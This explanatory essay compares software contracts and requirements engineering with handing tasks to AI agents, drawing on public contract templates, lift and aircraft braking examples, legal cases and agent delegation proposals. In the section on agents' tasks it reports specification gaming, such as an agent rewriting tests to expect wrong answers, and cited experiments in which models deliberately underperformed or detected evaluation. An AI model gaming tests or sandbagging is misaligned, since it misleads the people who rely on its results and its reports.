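# Requirements engineering and contract acceptance as models for delegating work to AI agents

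## The steps from a request to accepted work

An organisation that needs software and cannot write it usually hires a contractor, a human or firm that does the work under a contract. The client, the person or organisation that delegates the work and decides whether to accept it, has to describe the work well enough for a stranger to do it. Requirements engineering is the discipline that deals with this description. When the contractor delivers the work, the client has to find out whether it matches the description. In a procedure called contract acceptance, the client checks the work against agreed conditions, then takes it or sends it back.

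People now delegate the same kind of work to AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a browser or a command line. The client still has to describe the work and judge the result, so contracts seem like a natural model. A contract is a sequence of steps, each with a purpose, and it is less clear which steps still serve their purpose when an AI agent replaces the contractor.

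### An ordinary software contract

Public contracts are the easiest to follow from end to end because governments publish their contract templates. British public bodies hire firms to research, design and build digital services under the Government Commercial Agency's (GCA's) *Digital Outcomes and Specialists 7*, an agreement that runs from January 2026 to January 2032. GCA was called Crown Commercial Service (CCS) until April 2026, so some of the documents still use the old initials. The arrangement is routine, with 1,403 entries on the supplier list for *Lot 1*, the part of the agreement for digital projects with a defined outcome.

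Suppose that a town council buys through this agreement. Residents must telephone to have an old sofa collected, but the lines are always busy, so sofas end up on the pavement. At this stage the council has a need but no contractor, and perhaps nothing on paper. GCA advises clients to start by researching their own needs before they approach the market. The council's staff talk to residents and collection crews and then write a statement of requirements. A requirement is a statement of what the client needs to be true in the world once the work is done. The staff might write, with no mention of software, that any resident can arrange a collection at any hour without waiting on the telephone.

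The specification states what the delivered product must do, in a form that its builder can work from. For example, the booking page must show free slots for the next 28 days, close a slot once ten households have taken it, and send a confirmation by email. The council also writes the specification, along with the criteria for comparing bids, and publishes its requirements on GCA's online service. Firms bid against each other because the agreement has no option to award work without competition. The winning bid then becomes part of the contract. The general terms that CCS (2025) drew up for such contracts oblige the contractor to deliver work that complies with both the specification and its own bid, so the client can hold the contractor to what it promised in the bid.

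The next step is the statement of work, the contract document that sets scope, exclusions, deliverables, dates and conditions for one job. The template in GCA's *Framework Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Call-Off Schedules)* (2025) has boxes for the background, the phases of work, the key staff on both sides, what the contractor depends on, and a maximum price. Its central table has a row for each deliverable, with a description, a due date, a milestone and the acceptance criteria. An acceptance criterion is a condition, agreed before delivery, that the work must meet to be accepted. Both sides sign the statement of work. If the council later also wants reminders by text message, both sides sign a further statement of work or a formal variation of the first.

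The contractor then builds. Under the model text of *Call-Off Schedule 13 (Implementation Plan and Testing)* (2025), it submits an implementation plan, which the two sides have twenty working days to agree, and it must report any delay within two working days of becoming aware of it. If the council holds up the work, perhaps by failing to supply the crews' timetable, the CCS terms give the contractor extra time and its proven extra costs, on conditions that include notice within ten working days. The same terms require "reasonable skill and care" and good industry practice. General duties like these matter because every contract is what economists call incomplete, meaning that it does not settle what should happen in every situation.

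Before the council accepts the booking page, the page has to pass an acceptance test, which determines whether it meets the acceptance criteria. The contractor writes a test strategy within twenty working days of the contract's effective date, a test plan at least twenty working days before each test, and a test specification, with scripts and test data, at least ten working days before each test. The client approves the plan, and the contractor runs the tests. The client may send witnesses to check that the contractor follows the agreed procedure, but they take no part in carrying it out. The contractor then writes a test report that lists which criteria the work met, which it failed and which nobody tested, with explanations, and the two sides assign each fault one of five severity levels. If the tests succeed, the client issues a Satisfaction Certificate.

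The contractor remains responsible for implementing the work in accordance with the contract, whether or not a certificate has been issued. The Cabinet Office and the Government Legal Department are stricter about contracts above roughly £20 million. In their guidance to the *Model Services Contract* (2025), they advise that a public client should never "accept" a service but should instead give an authority to proceed, which leaves the risk of missing the specification with the contractor.

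The certificate releases the milestone payment. The contractor sends an invoice itemising what it has delivered. Once the client has verified that the invoice is valid and undisputed, it pays within thirty days. The client may withhold payment for services delivered only in part or not at all. A warranty covers all obvious defects for at least ninety days from delivery. GCA tells clients to state the warranty period for software in the order form rather than rely on the default in the general terms.

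Most contracts never reach the last step, the dispute, but the possibility of one affects all the earlier steps. If the two sides cannot agree on the implementation plan, or on how serious an unresolved fault is, the question goes to a dispute resolution procedure. The guidance to the *Model Services Contract* warns that this procedure can be "onerous and time consuming", so it urges clients to be reasonable when they reject a contractor's plan.

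### Verification and validation

Engineers separate two questions that a client can easily confuse, which NASA's systems engineering handbook calls verification and validation. In verification, engineers compare the product with its specification to answer "Was the end product realized right?" In validation, they answer "Was the right end product realized?" by checking whether the product does what the customer intended in the place where people will use it. GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* credits the distinction to the software engineer Barry Boehm, who in 1984 contrasted building the product right with building the right product.

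At NASA, engineers or technicians usually perform verification tests, using instruments under controlled conditions. Validation tests put the product in realistic conditions with typical users and compare its performance with a document that describes how the system will operate in practice. A project can combine the tests to save money, but verification and validation still have separate purposes.

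The council's booking page could pass the first check and fail the second. The page shows 28 days of slots, closes each slot at ten households and sends its emails, exactly as specified. But most of the people who used to telephone turn out to be elderly and have no email address, so they go on telephoning and the sofas stay on the pavement. The contractor has done nothing wrong. The tests under *Call-Off Schedule 13 (Implementation Plan and Testing)* are verification, because they measure the work against success criteria that both sides agreed in advance. A contractor who passes them is due its certificate and payment. The client is responsible for the gap between the specification and the need, unless one of the criteria covers what residents manage to do with the page.

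### What an AI agent does with the task

A coding agent goes through the whole sequence in a few minutes or less. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes a set of runs on a repository (a project's files and their history) containing a small web program of about 600 lines, in which Schmalbach had planted faults. One fault made the sign-up form reject valid email addresses that contain a plus sign. The agent received a fresh copy of the repository and a short bug report like one a colleague might write. It could read and edit files and run the existing tests, but it was told not to install packages, use the network or commit changes to the project's history. It looked through the code, changed it, ran the tests and stopped with a final message, its only report. The run produced a patch, a set of proposed changes to the files. Runs with plain prompts like this one averaged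 33 seconds and about eight tool uses.

Schmalbach then checked the results in ways the agents had not seen. In several tasks, this included held-out tests, which are acceptance tests that whoever does the work cannot see while doing it. All 64 runs passed. The experiment tested whether a written "delegation contract" makes the work easier to review, but the runs also show how closely an agent's task can resemble a small contract, in which someone states the work and its limits, the agent returns the work with a report, and someone else decides whether to accept it.

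The timing is very different from a contract's, though. Under the British schedule, a test plan is due four working weeks before the test. At 33 seconds a run, an agent could make several thousand deliveries in one working week.

The other difference is in what passing a test proves. Specification gaming means satisfying the stated goal or its measure while defeating its purpose. Another of Schmalbach's planted faults made the program compare a time in seconds with a time in milliseconds, which caused two tests of the log-in system to fail. An agent told only to get those tests to pass could correct the units, or it could rewrite the tests to expect the wrong answer. Every test would pass either way, but the log-in would work only if the agent had corrected the units. No specification gaming occurred in any of the 64 runs, which is mildly reassuring, but the tasks were small and clearly specified.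 Schmalbach acknowledges that a study of gaming would need harder tasks.

Human contractors also cut corners, usually for a reason such as saving hours, but an AI agent's reason is harder to identify. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe specification gaming as a system exploiting loopholes in the measure its designers gave it. They think that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they also cite controlled experiments in which models deliberately underperformed on evaluations or detected that they were being evaluated. A client who sees only the passing tests cannot tell whether an agent with a hidden agenda produced them. The remedy may well depend on the reason, however, because a penalty clause works on someone who minds losing money.

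### The contract steps and their equivalents

The table sets each step of the contract beside its nearest counterpart when a client delegates directly to an agent.

| Step | In the contract | In an agent's task |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Client researches it; often no document | Unchanged: the client still has to know it |
| Requirement and specification | Client writes them; contractor answers with a binding bid | The prompt, plus any files the agent can read; no bid |
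| Statement of work | Both sides agree and sign it | Scope stated in the prompt; permissions for files, commands and network; no signature |
| Delivery | Contractor hands over the deliverables | A patch, a document, or an action already carried out |
| Test report | Contractor writes it | The agent's final report |
| Acceptance test | Contractor runs it; client may send witnesses | Automated tests, some of them held out; human review |
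| Acceptance | Client issues a certificate | The client merges the patch into the main code, or just starts using the result |
| Payment | Client pays an invoice after the certificate | Usage fees, usually due whether or not the client keeps the result |
| Warranty | Contractor answers for obvious defects for at least 90 days | **No equivalent:** the client pays for another run |
| Dispute | Either side can invoke a set procedure | **No equivalent:** the client rewrites the prompt or discards the work |
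| Liability | Contractor owes damages up to a cap | **No equivalent in the agent:** at most, whatever the provider's terms allow |
| Reputation | Contractor wants to win the next job | **No equivalent for a single run:** the provider has a reputation, the run has none |

The upper part of the table, on describing and checking the work, maps fairly well onto AI agents, but the lower part, on giving somebody a reason to care how the work turns out, hardly maps at all. Tomašev and colleagues define delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability along with the task. Permissions transfer authority to an agent, but accountability stays with the person who wrote the prompt, because the agent owns nothing and is party to no contract.

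The council's rights therefore depend on who uses the agent. If the council's contractor has an agent write the booking page, the council keeps every right in the table, because the contractor owes the same deliverables however it produces them. CCS already makes a contractor answer for its subcontractors' acts as if they were its own. If a council employee prompts the agent directly, the council has none of the rights in the lower rows and must rely on the upper rows for the protection that warranty, liability and reputation would otherwise help provide.

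How well acceptance tests can protect the client depends partly on the task. Tomašev and colleagues rate tasks by how easily somebody can check the outcome and how far anyone can undo the effects. A mathematical proof is easy to check by machine, while open-ended research is not. A patch waiting for approval does no harm if the client declines it, which partly makes up for the lack of a warranty. But when an agent deletes a database, emails a customer or executes a trade, the work takes effect as the agent does it, so a later acceptance test comes too late for the client to refuse it.

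## Turning a need into a testable requirement

When an agent's work takes effect immediately, the client has to prevent mistakes mainly through the task description. Requirements engineers have a precise account of how to turn a client's need into something a builder can build and a tester can test.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

The computer scientists Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson published the account in 1997, in an article called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". Zave recalls that the two felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood the underlying questions better. In the same year Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, explained the idea with a lift. He separates the machine, which is the computer with the software that somebody is going to write, from the environment, the part of the world where people will notice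 its effects. The account then has three parts:

- The requirement, R, is a condition in the environment that the client wants the machine to bring about.
- The domain assumptions, D, are facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. (Jackson uses the letter E for them.)
- The specification, S, is a condition on the events and states that the machine and the environment share, such as a signal from a sensor.

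The three parts fit together if D and S entail R, which logicians write as D, S ⊢ R.

Suppose R is that the lift car rises to a floor and stops there. The software can only switch a motor and read a sensor, so it depends on facts about the lift. In Jackson's example, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor starting, the floor sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car rises another 8 inches after the motor stops. S can therefore simply require the software to set the motor to "up", switch it on, wait for the sensor to come on, and switch the motor off. The car then stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If worn parts let it coast for 14 inches instead of 8, the software still meets S, but the car stops almost six inches above the floor.

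D and S entail R only if someone who has D and S can deduce R without knowing anything else about lifts. If the deduction needs another fact, that fact belongs in D, where somebody who knows lifts can check it. Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach this condition as the "Zave–Jackson Validation Formula". "Validation" is apt because an engineer can verify S on the machine but has to look at the world to find out whether D is true. The council's booking page failed because it relied on an unwritten assumption about the world, that residents who telephone also have email.

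Some requirements cannot be met by any specification S. A building's owner might want the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no software can meet the requirement until somebody changes the equipment.

### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 carrying 70 people ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, and two of them died. The official accident report describes the braking logic in detail (transcribed online by the University of Bielefeld, 1996).

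An A320 slows down on the runway with wheel brakes, with spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and with reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the aircraft's automatic systems lock them until it has landed. These systems have no direct way to detect a runway, so they rely on sensors in the landing gear. The reversers unlock only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. The spoilers unlock under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides are turning faster than 72 knots. For the reversers, the reasoning runs:

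- D: the aircraft is on the runway if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- S: the reversers are available if and only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- R: the reversers are available if and only if the aircraft is on the runway.

R follows from D and S, but D was false that day. The crew had heard warnings of sudden changes in the wind and were flying about 20 knots faster than the normal minimum approach speed. The aircraft was banked to the right against a crosswind, so its right gear touched first, 770 metres along the runway. At that speed the wings still carried much of the weight. The left gear touched nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres, and until then the pilots had almost no means of braking. The spoilers and reversers started working once the left gear was down. The wheel brakes, which depend on wheel speed, started working about four seconds later. The 1,275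 metres of wet runway beyond the point where the left gear touched were too short for the aircraft to stop. It passed the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on.

The locks met their specification throughout, and half of D was true. Compressed shock absorbers did mean that the aircraft was down, so the protection against deployment in flight was sound. The other half, that an aircraft on the runway always has its weight on both sides, was false. The locks would have passed every test that pressed on both gears and checked that the reversers unlocked.

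The logic was one of several things that went wrong. The investigators criticised the crew for ignoring a tailwind shown on their instruments and for trying to brake when they should have abandoned the landing. Water on the runway and worn tyres made the braking worse. But the crew could not override the locks, so they had no way to correct for the failure of D.

The landing has become a standard teaching example. In the lecture *why is software so hard?*, MIT computer scientist Daniel Jackson (2007) presents what he labels a simplified version, in which the reversers work only once the wheels are turning, and the wheels slide on water without turning. According to the accident report, the reversers depended on the shock absorbers instead. In both versions, the fault is an assumption about the world that the software could not check.

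### "Clean up the customer list"

Suppose the sales manager of a mail-order company gives an AI agent access to the customer file and types "clean up the customer list". The agent could correct spellings, merge rows, reformat telephone numbers or delete everyone who has not ordered lately, and any of these would fit the request. Aalto University's software course *Requirements, Tasks, and Specifications* uses a similar request, "Make a tool that summarizes grades", and recommends asking the model to restate the task, the required behaviour and the acceptance criteria before it writes any code. Its rule of thumb is that a specification is not ready if a tester cannot tell what the correct behaviour would be.

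The first step is to find out why the manager wants a cleaner customer list. Last spring some households received two catalogues, and some people who had asked for no more post received one anyway. So her requirement is that every household that has bought something in the past three years, and has not refused post, receives one copy of the spring catalogue. This requirement mentions neither the list nor the agent. To meet it, she needs a mailing file rather than a cleaner list. The agent can produce that file without changing the original list, which removes the risk of a deletion she cannot undo.

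The next step is to define the terms. Jackson advises writing a recognition rule for each basic term, so that two people looking at the same case will agree on whether the term applies. He would not use "flight" as a basic term in an airline system, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts, or whether two combined flights count as one. "Household" has the same problem, so the manager defines it as all customers who share a postal address, including the flat number.

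"Refused post" is harder because the file's "no post" box records what the staff entered, and she cares about what the customer asked for. Jackson gives an example of the same confusion from the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where an indicator showed that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator detected only whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve.

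The manager then has to write down what else must be true if a correct mailing file is to put the right catalogues through the right doors. The agent cannot learn these things from the customer file:

- The address on file is where the customer lives, rather than where an employer pays the bills.
- An empty "no post" box means that the customer has not objected. (In fact, a colleague who answers the telephone keeps refusals in a separate spreadsheet.)
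- Two rows with the same address belong to one household. This is false for a block of flats if the staff left out the flat numbers.
- The file contains every sale from the past three years, including those in the company's shop.
- The printer posts one catalogue per row and does not combine this file with last year's.

Any of these domain assumptions (D) could prove false, as the one at Warsaw did. The manager can check most of them in an afternoon by asking colleagues. Given access to more files, the agent might find the spreadsheet, but only if it had a reason to look.

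### Wording that a tester can use

The next step is to write the specification. In 2009 Alistair Mavin and colleagues at the engine maker Rolls-Royce published sentence patterns for requirements called EARS, the Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax. Each pattern opens with a fixed keyword or none, so the writer has to decide whether a rule always applies or applies only under some condition. In the table, an "eligible" row has an order in the past three years and no refusal in either the customer file or the colleague's spreadsheet.

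| Pattern | Form | For the catalogue mailing |
|---|---|---|
| Ubiquitous | The [system] shall … | The agent shall leave the customer file unchanged. |
| Event-driven | When [trigger], the [system] shall … | When several eligible rows share an address, the agent shall copy only the one with the latest order to the mailing file. |
| State-driven | While [state], the [system] shall … | While the refusals spreadsheet is unavailable, the agent shall not produce a mailing file. |
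| Unwanted behaviour | If [trigger], then the [system] shall … | If an eligible row has no postcode, then the agent shall put it in a separate file for the manager. |
| Optional feature | Where [feature], the [system] shall … | Where the company has a list of returned catalogues, the agent shall leave out the addresses on it. |

Writers can combine the keywords for more complicated rules. EARS calls all these sentences requirements, but in Zave and Jackson's terms they are specifications, because they describe what the agent does, not what arrives at the door. The event-driven pattern resembles a form that Jackson proposed for specifications: whenever a condition is true, cause an event within a set time.

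A sentence can follow a pattern and still be a bad requirement. The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, in its 2018 edition, lists nine characteristics for a single requirement:

- necessary: without it, the result would lack something that the client needs;
- appropriate: it has the right amount of detail for its level and does not dictate the design without cause;
- unambiguous: it has only one reading;
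- complete: a reader needs no further information to understand it;
- singular: it covers one thing;
- feasible: somebody can achieve it within the limits of cost, time and technology;
- verifiable: somebody can show whether the work meets it;
- correct: it represents the need it came from accurately;
- conforming: it follows the organisation's agreed template and style.

Under the standard, a set of requirements should also be complete and consistent as a whole, and should avoid subjective words such as "easy to use" and loopholes such as "if possible". "Clean up the customer list" is ambiguous, incomplete and impossible to verify, and it combines several jobs. A careful reader can spot these faults from the text alone, but can't judge that way whether a requirement is correct. The sentence about shared addresses is clear and testable, but it would still be wrong if half the flat numbers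 were missing.

The last step is to add a measure. Suzanne and James Robertson, who developed the Volere requirements template, call this a fit criterion: a measurement that tells a tester whether a solution satisfies the requirement. Without one, the manager could accept the mailing file because it looks tidy. She might write three for the file itself:

- A script finds that no address appears twice in the mailing file and that the customer file has not changed.
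- An assistant picks 200 eligible households at random from the order records and finds all of them in the mailing file.
- The assistant picks 200 rows at random from the mailing file and finds none that belongs to someone who refused post or has not bought anything for three years.

With the two samples, the manager can find households that the agent wrongly left out and households that it wrongly included. If a sample of 200 contains no errors, the manager can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1.5%. The assistant has to check the samples against the original orders and the refusals spreadsheet, because a check against the agent's own summary would repeat its mistakes.

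Checks on the file still measure S. A criterion for R would be the number of complaints and returned catalogues in the month after the mailing. The manager would get this number too late to decide whether to accept the file, but would learn from it that people had moved house.

### A file that passes the wrong test

Suppose the manager had skipped these steps and told the agent that the list is clean when no email address appears twice. This criterion is unambiguous, and a script can check it in a second. The table applies it to six customers, all of whom bought something recently.

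| Customer and address | Email on file | Refused post? | File that passes the email test | File that meets the need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Berg, 4 Mill Lane | Anna's own | No | Included | Included |
| A. Berg, 4 Mill Lane | Anna's work | No | Included | Left out |
| Tom Hale, 9 Station Road | Hale farm office | No | Included | Included |
| Ruth Hale, 2 Church Row | Hale farm office | No | Left out | Included |
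| Ivan Petrov, 7 Quay Street | Ivan's own | No | Included | Included |
| Joan Pike, 1 Hill View | Joan's own | Yes | Included | Left out |

The file passes, but it is wrong for three of the five addresses: Anna Berg gets two catalogues, Ruth Hale gets none, and Joan Pike gets one she had refused. An agent can produce this result while doing exactly what the manager asked. The criterion would accept even an empty file. It also treats each email address as one household, much as the A320's logic treated two compressed shock absorbers as proof that the aircraft had landed.

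### Evidence on writing and eliciting requirements

The manager mostly goes wrong by leaving things out, and an early experiment suggests that people can learn to leave out less. In *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 32 people with little or no background in language technology to two kinds of training. They dropped two who disengaged, which left 15 in each group. Before training, each participant looked at working examples of a simple game and a chatbot and wrote prompts to reproduce them. After training, they did the same with a different game and chatbot.

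The training lasted 40 minutes. One group practised stating requirements using a tutoring program that compared each attempt with an expert's list. The program gave hints about what was missing and used vague wording to generate visibly faulty games. For example, a learner who wrote only that keys move the pieces might see a Tetris piece travel upwards. The other group watched a 20-minute video on prompt writing and practised with ChatGPT. The researchers scored each prompt by averaging the share of the expert's requirements it stated correctly and the share of the wanted features that appeared when they gave the prompt to GPT-4o.

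The group that practised requirements rose from 21.9% to 40.9%, a gain of 19.1 points before rounding, while the other group gained 0.7 points. Almost all the improvement came from fewer omissions, which fell from 5.6 to 3.2 per person. Wrong or ambiguous requirements rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Omissions correlated negatively with the quality of the model's output (−0.49), while wrong requirements had almost no correlation with it (0.05). The second correlation is weak evidence because participants wrote so few wrong requirements.

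Software made up for only part of the difference. When Ma and colleagues ran the prompts through a popular automatic rewriting tool, the video group's gain rose to 7.3 points. The tool added some common features, such as a message for a tied game. But 51 prompts lacked the instruction to cross out the winning cells, a peculiarity of one of the games, and the tool added it to none of them. The colleague's spreadsheet of refusals is a similar peculiarity.

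The experiment was small, and scores after training were still low, with a maximum of 63%. The requirements group also spent longer on its final prompts (19 minutes against 14) and got much better feedback while practising. Ma and colleagues suspect that the feedback was key, so the result may be due as much to good tutoring as to requirements.

The models are also old now. When Ma and colleagues repeated the scoring with a stronger model, o3-mini, the gains were 23 points and 2 points, which suggests that the written requirements mattered more with a model that was better at following instructions. But neither model acted as an agent that could search the client's files or ask a question before it started. The participants also had a finished example to copy from, while the sales manager has to work out what she wants.

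Research on agents offers her little help with that. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers. Of these, 26 dealt with requirements, the fewest for any stage of development, compared with 215 on testing. These papers are about building agents as software products, so they apply only indirectly to a client who gives an agent one job. The better-developed methods enforce rules that somebody has already written. In one, somebody must first decide that a request for a bonus payment has to name the employee, the amount and the reason. Software around the agent's tools then blocks the payment until the request includes all three, and asks for any that are missing.

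The evidence is thinner on elicitation, the work of finding out what people need when they may not have put it into words. Ge and colleagues describe interviews with six employees about a chatbot for personnel questions. The employees' worries about unreliable answers became requirements that the chatbot cite its sources and decline to answer when it had none. Nobody compared the interviews with another method, so it is unclear how much the interviews missed.

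Another tool, Yuma, has an agent question the client about goals and constraints, write a specification and propose a design for the client to approve. That is close to what the sales manager needs. Its developers have demonstrated it on an assistant for literature reviews but have not yet done user studies, so there is no evidence yet on whether its questions would reveal a colleague's spreadsheet.

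## The statement of work: scope, authority and required evidence

A specification describes what the finished product must do. The client and builder must also agree on which tasks the job includes, what the client will supply, what the builder may access or change, and what evidence the builder should deliver with the result. In a contract, these points go into the statement of work. IT projects often fail because the parties do not fully understand the work or how they will judge its success, according to the Georgia Technology Authority's *Statement of Work*, a template for the US state's agencies.

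### The parts and what each one prevents

The table shows what the town council might write for its booking page.

| Part | Entry for the booking page | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Residents can arrange a collection at any hour without waiting on the telephone | The contractor makes choices that fit the specification but not the need |
| Scope | The booking page and its confirmation emails | The two sides disagree about which tasks the price covers |
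| Exclusions | No changes to the software that plans the crews' routes | Each side expects the other to do a task, or the contractor alters something the council wanted left alone |
| Deliverables | The working page, its source code and a guide for staff | The contractor reports weeks of effort, but the council has nothing to test |
| Client duties | The council supplies the crews' timetable by 1 March | The contractor waits, and the two sides argue about who pays for the delay |
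| Constraints | The page opens before the new collection charges start | The page works but arrives too late to be useful |
| Reporting | A weekly report, and a named person who handles problems | The council first hears of a problem on the delivery date |

Clients' most common mistake is confusing deliverables with activities. The Iowa Department of Management contrasts "configure system", which describes effort, with "configuration guide completed", which describes something a client can inspect. Georgia's template gives every deliverable its own acceptance criteria, due date and named approver, so the contractor knows whose approval counts.

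Client duties are easy to forget because the client usually writes the first draft. George Washington University's *Appendix B*, a guide to statements of work, covers what the contractor needs from the client. It also warns that without an agreed baseline, the two sides will be managing changes to an unknown scope. For example, they can't tell whether a request for text-message reminders is a change if nobody wrote down whether reminders were part of the job.

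The sources disagree more about assumptions. Colorado State University's *Developing Statement of Work (SOW)* has clients list them under scope. The Georgia Technology Authority tells clients not to write assumptions at all, but to turn each one into a statement of scope, an acceptance criterion, an entry in the risk plan or a duty for a named person. This stricter rule would have helped the council. "Residents have email" could stay in a list of assumptions for months without anyone checking it. The page would fail if the assumption were rewritten as the acceptance criterion "a resident without email can book a collection" and tested.

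A statement of work should be worded as carefully as a specification. The Department of Defense's *Handbook for Preparation of Statement of Work (SOW)* (1996) warns against "any", "either" and "and/or", because they give the contractor a choice that the client may not have intended. Writers should repeat nouns rather than use pronouns, and put only one task in each numbered paragraph. They should also say which part of a standard applies, because when no part was named, contractors assumed the whole document applied and charged for it.

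More detail makes a statement of work longer. According to the handbook, the US Army's 1908 requirements for the Wright brothers' aircraft fitted on one page with the other contract conditions, while the Air Force's 1986 requirements for a fighter ran to 85 pages.

### Design and performance specifications

The guides also differ on whether a statement of work should specify the method. Georgia and the Department of Defense want it to set out results and leave the method to the contractor, while Colorado State University includes both. The choice affects who pays if the specification is wrong.

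American courts distinguish two kinds of specification. A design specification prescribes the materials and method the contractor must use. A performance specification sets a result, and the contractor chooses how to reach it, "assuming a corresponding responsibility for that selection", according to a definition the Court of Federal Claims quoted in a case about a leaking roof. If the council told the contractor which database to use and how to lay out the tables, it would be writing a design specification. "Nine out of ten residents can book a collection within three minutes" would be a performance specification. One contract can contain both kinds, as the law firm Cohen Seglias notes, so a court looks at what each requirement obliges the contractor to do.

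The leading case on faulty design specifications is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Spearin* (1918). Spearin, a contractor, agreed to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard following the government's plans. The plans required him to move a section of a sewer that ran through the site, and prescribed the location, dimensions and materials of the replacement. He built the section as required, and the government accepted it. About a year later, heavy rain coincided with a high tide. Water backed up, the new section burst in several places, and the excavation for the dock flooded.

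The cause was a dam in a connecting sewer, outside the area where Spearin was working. It appeared on neither the city's plans nor the government's, and the officials in charge did not know about it. They knew that the sewers had overflowed before, but nobody told Spearin. In Zave and Jackson's terms, Spearin's sewer met its specification, but the specification relied on a false domain assumption, that the connecting sewer was clear.

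Repairs would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to resume work unless the government took responsibility for the damage and for the danger of another flood. The government insisted that he was responsible, and after fifteen months of investigation and letters, the Secretary of the Navy cancelled the contract. The Supreme Court upheld an award to Spearin of $141,180.86, which covered the $81,180.86 he had spent beyond what the government had paid him and the $60,000 profit he would have made.

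The Court accepted that a contractor who promises a result for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties. But it held that a client who prescribes a sewer's dimensions and location implicitly promises that a sewer built that way will be adequate. The contract required bidders to examine the site and the contractor to check the plans. Neither duty, the Court held, obliged Spearin to judge whether the government's design would work.

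A client makes no such promise with a performance specification. In the Federal Circuit's *Sheffield Korte Joint Venture v. Secretary of the Army* (2025), a contractor had agreed to design and build an Army Reserve centre in Maryland for about $21.4 million. It read the Army's concept drawings as showing one central system for collecting stormwater, but found that local rules required many small ones, so it claimed $1.8 million for the change. The court rejected the claim because the drawings showed only an approximate system and the contract left the contractor to design one that complied with local rules. The contractor also had to repay $418,406 that the Army had already paid towards the work.

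A few words can decide which rule applies. In *Balfour Beatty Construction, LLC v. GSA*, another dispute over a government building, one drawing required the contractor to match an existing 18-inch foundation, while the government's calculations called for a 24-inch slab. A contract appeals board thought the contractor should have asked about the conflict before the award. The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that "match existing foundations" was precise enough to be a design specification, according to the law firm WSHB's summary, *Federal Circuit Clarifies Limits of Design Liability in GSA Contract Dispute*.

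### Who bears the risk when an agent does the work

A client who prompts an agent without hiring a contractor bears the loss from a faulty method, whether the client prescribed the method or specified only the result. Hiring a contractor would shift that loss only in the second case, where the contractor is responsible for the method even if an agent chose it.

Performance specifications therefore no longer have the advantage of transferring risk to the builder, but they still let the builder use a method that may be better than any the client knows. This matters a great deal to a sales manager who cannot program. She might reasonably prescribe the method only where a mistake would be serious. For example, she could require the agent to work on a copy of the customer file but let it decide how to match the addresses.

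Spearin's contract required him to report discrepancies in the plans promptly, and he stopped work when it became unsafe to continue. She can write both into an agent's instructions too, by requiring it to report any conflict between documents and listing the conditions under which it must stop.

### Three written forms for agents

Schmalbach's delegation contract is the simplest of three recent proposals. It has four parts:

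- The task sets out the objective, the scope, what the agent should leave alone and the criteria for success.
- The authority lists the files the agent may change, the commands it may run and the actions it must not take.
- The work package is the result together with evidence, such as a list of changed files, test results and known limitations.
- The acceptance context names who will review the work and by what criteria.

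These parts cover most of an ordinary statement of work, but none of them is for the client's duties.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, propose a longer document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, for agents that act across several systems. They prefer "policy" to "contract" because requirements alone cannot enforce obligations on both sides, so the organisation still has to handle accountability. Before writing one, a team has to justify using an agent at all and name a measurable advantage, such as a 20% reduction in delays when patients leave hospital. In one of their two examples, reviewing code changes, an agent is not justified because a simpler use of a language model would do.

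The policy covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance, and evolution. Authority has three tiers, which Arora and colleagues illustrate with a group of agents that prepare patients to leave hospital:

- **Autonomous:** the agents may act without review. They may read a patient's chart and compare lists of medication.
- **Advisory:** the agents may propose an action, but a human has to approve it first. They may draft discharge instructions for a clinician.
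- **Prohibited:** the agents may never take the action, whatever instructions they receive. They may not sign discharge orders or send instructions to the patient.

The advisory tier helps with actions that take effect immediately, because a clinician can still reject a draft.

The purpose part includes conditions for stopping. The hospital agents give up control if, for example, chart data is still missing after two hours. The evolution part covers changes to the agent itself. If the hospital upgrades the model, it must retest whether the agents respect the three tiers and refer problems to a clinician when they should. A contract's list of key staff serves a similar function, since the client agreed to particular people doing the work. Arora and colleagues developed the policy with advice from two experienced practitioners, but they have not yet tested it on a real system.

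The third proposal concentrates on what an agent may consume. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The team found out when it received a bill for $47,000. Ye and Tan define a contract as C = (I, O, S, R, T, Φ, Ψ), where:

- I and O specify the inputs and the outputs;
- S lists the tools and other skills the agent may use;
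- R is a set of resource budgets;
- T sets the start time and the maximum duration;
- Φ contains the success criteria;
- Ψ contains the conditions that end the contract, whether or not the agent has succeeded.

R might allow 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure usage), 50 calls to outside services and $5 of other costs. The contract ends when any one of these budgets runs out. If an agent passes parts of the job to other agents, their combined budgets cannot exceed its own.

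Each success criterion φᵢ has a weight wᵢ, and the contract counts as fulfilled when the weights of the criteria that the work meets reach a threshold θ:

Σ wᵢ · 1[φᵢ] ≥ θ

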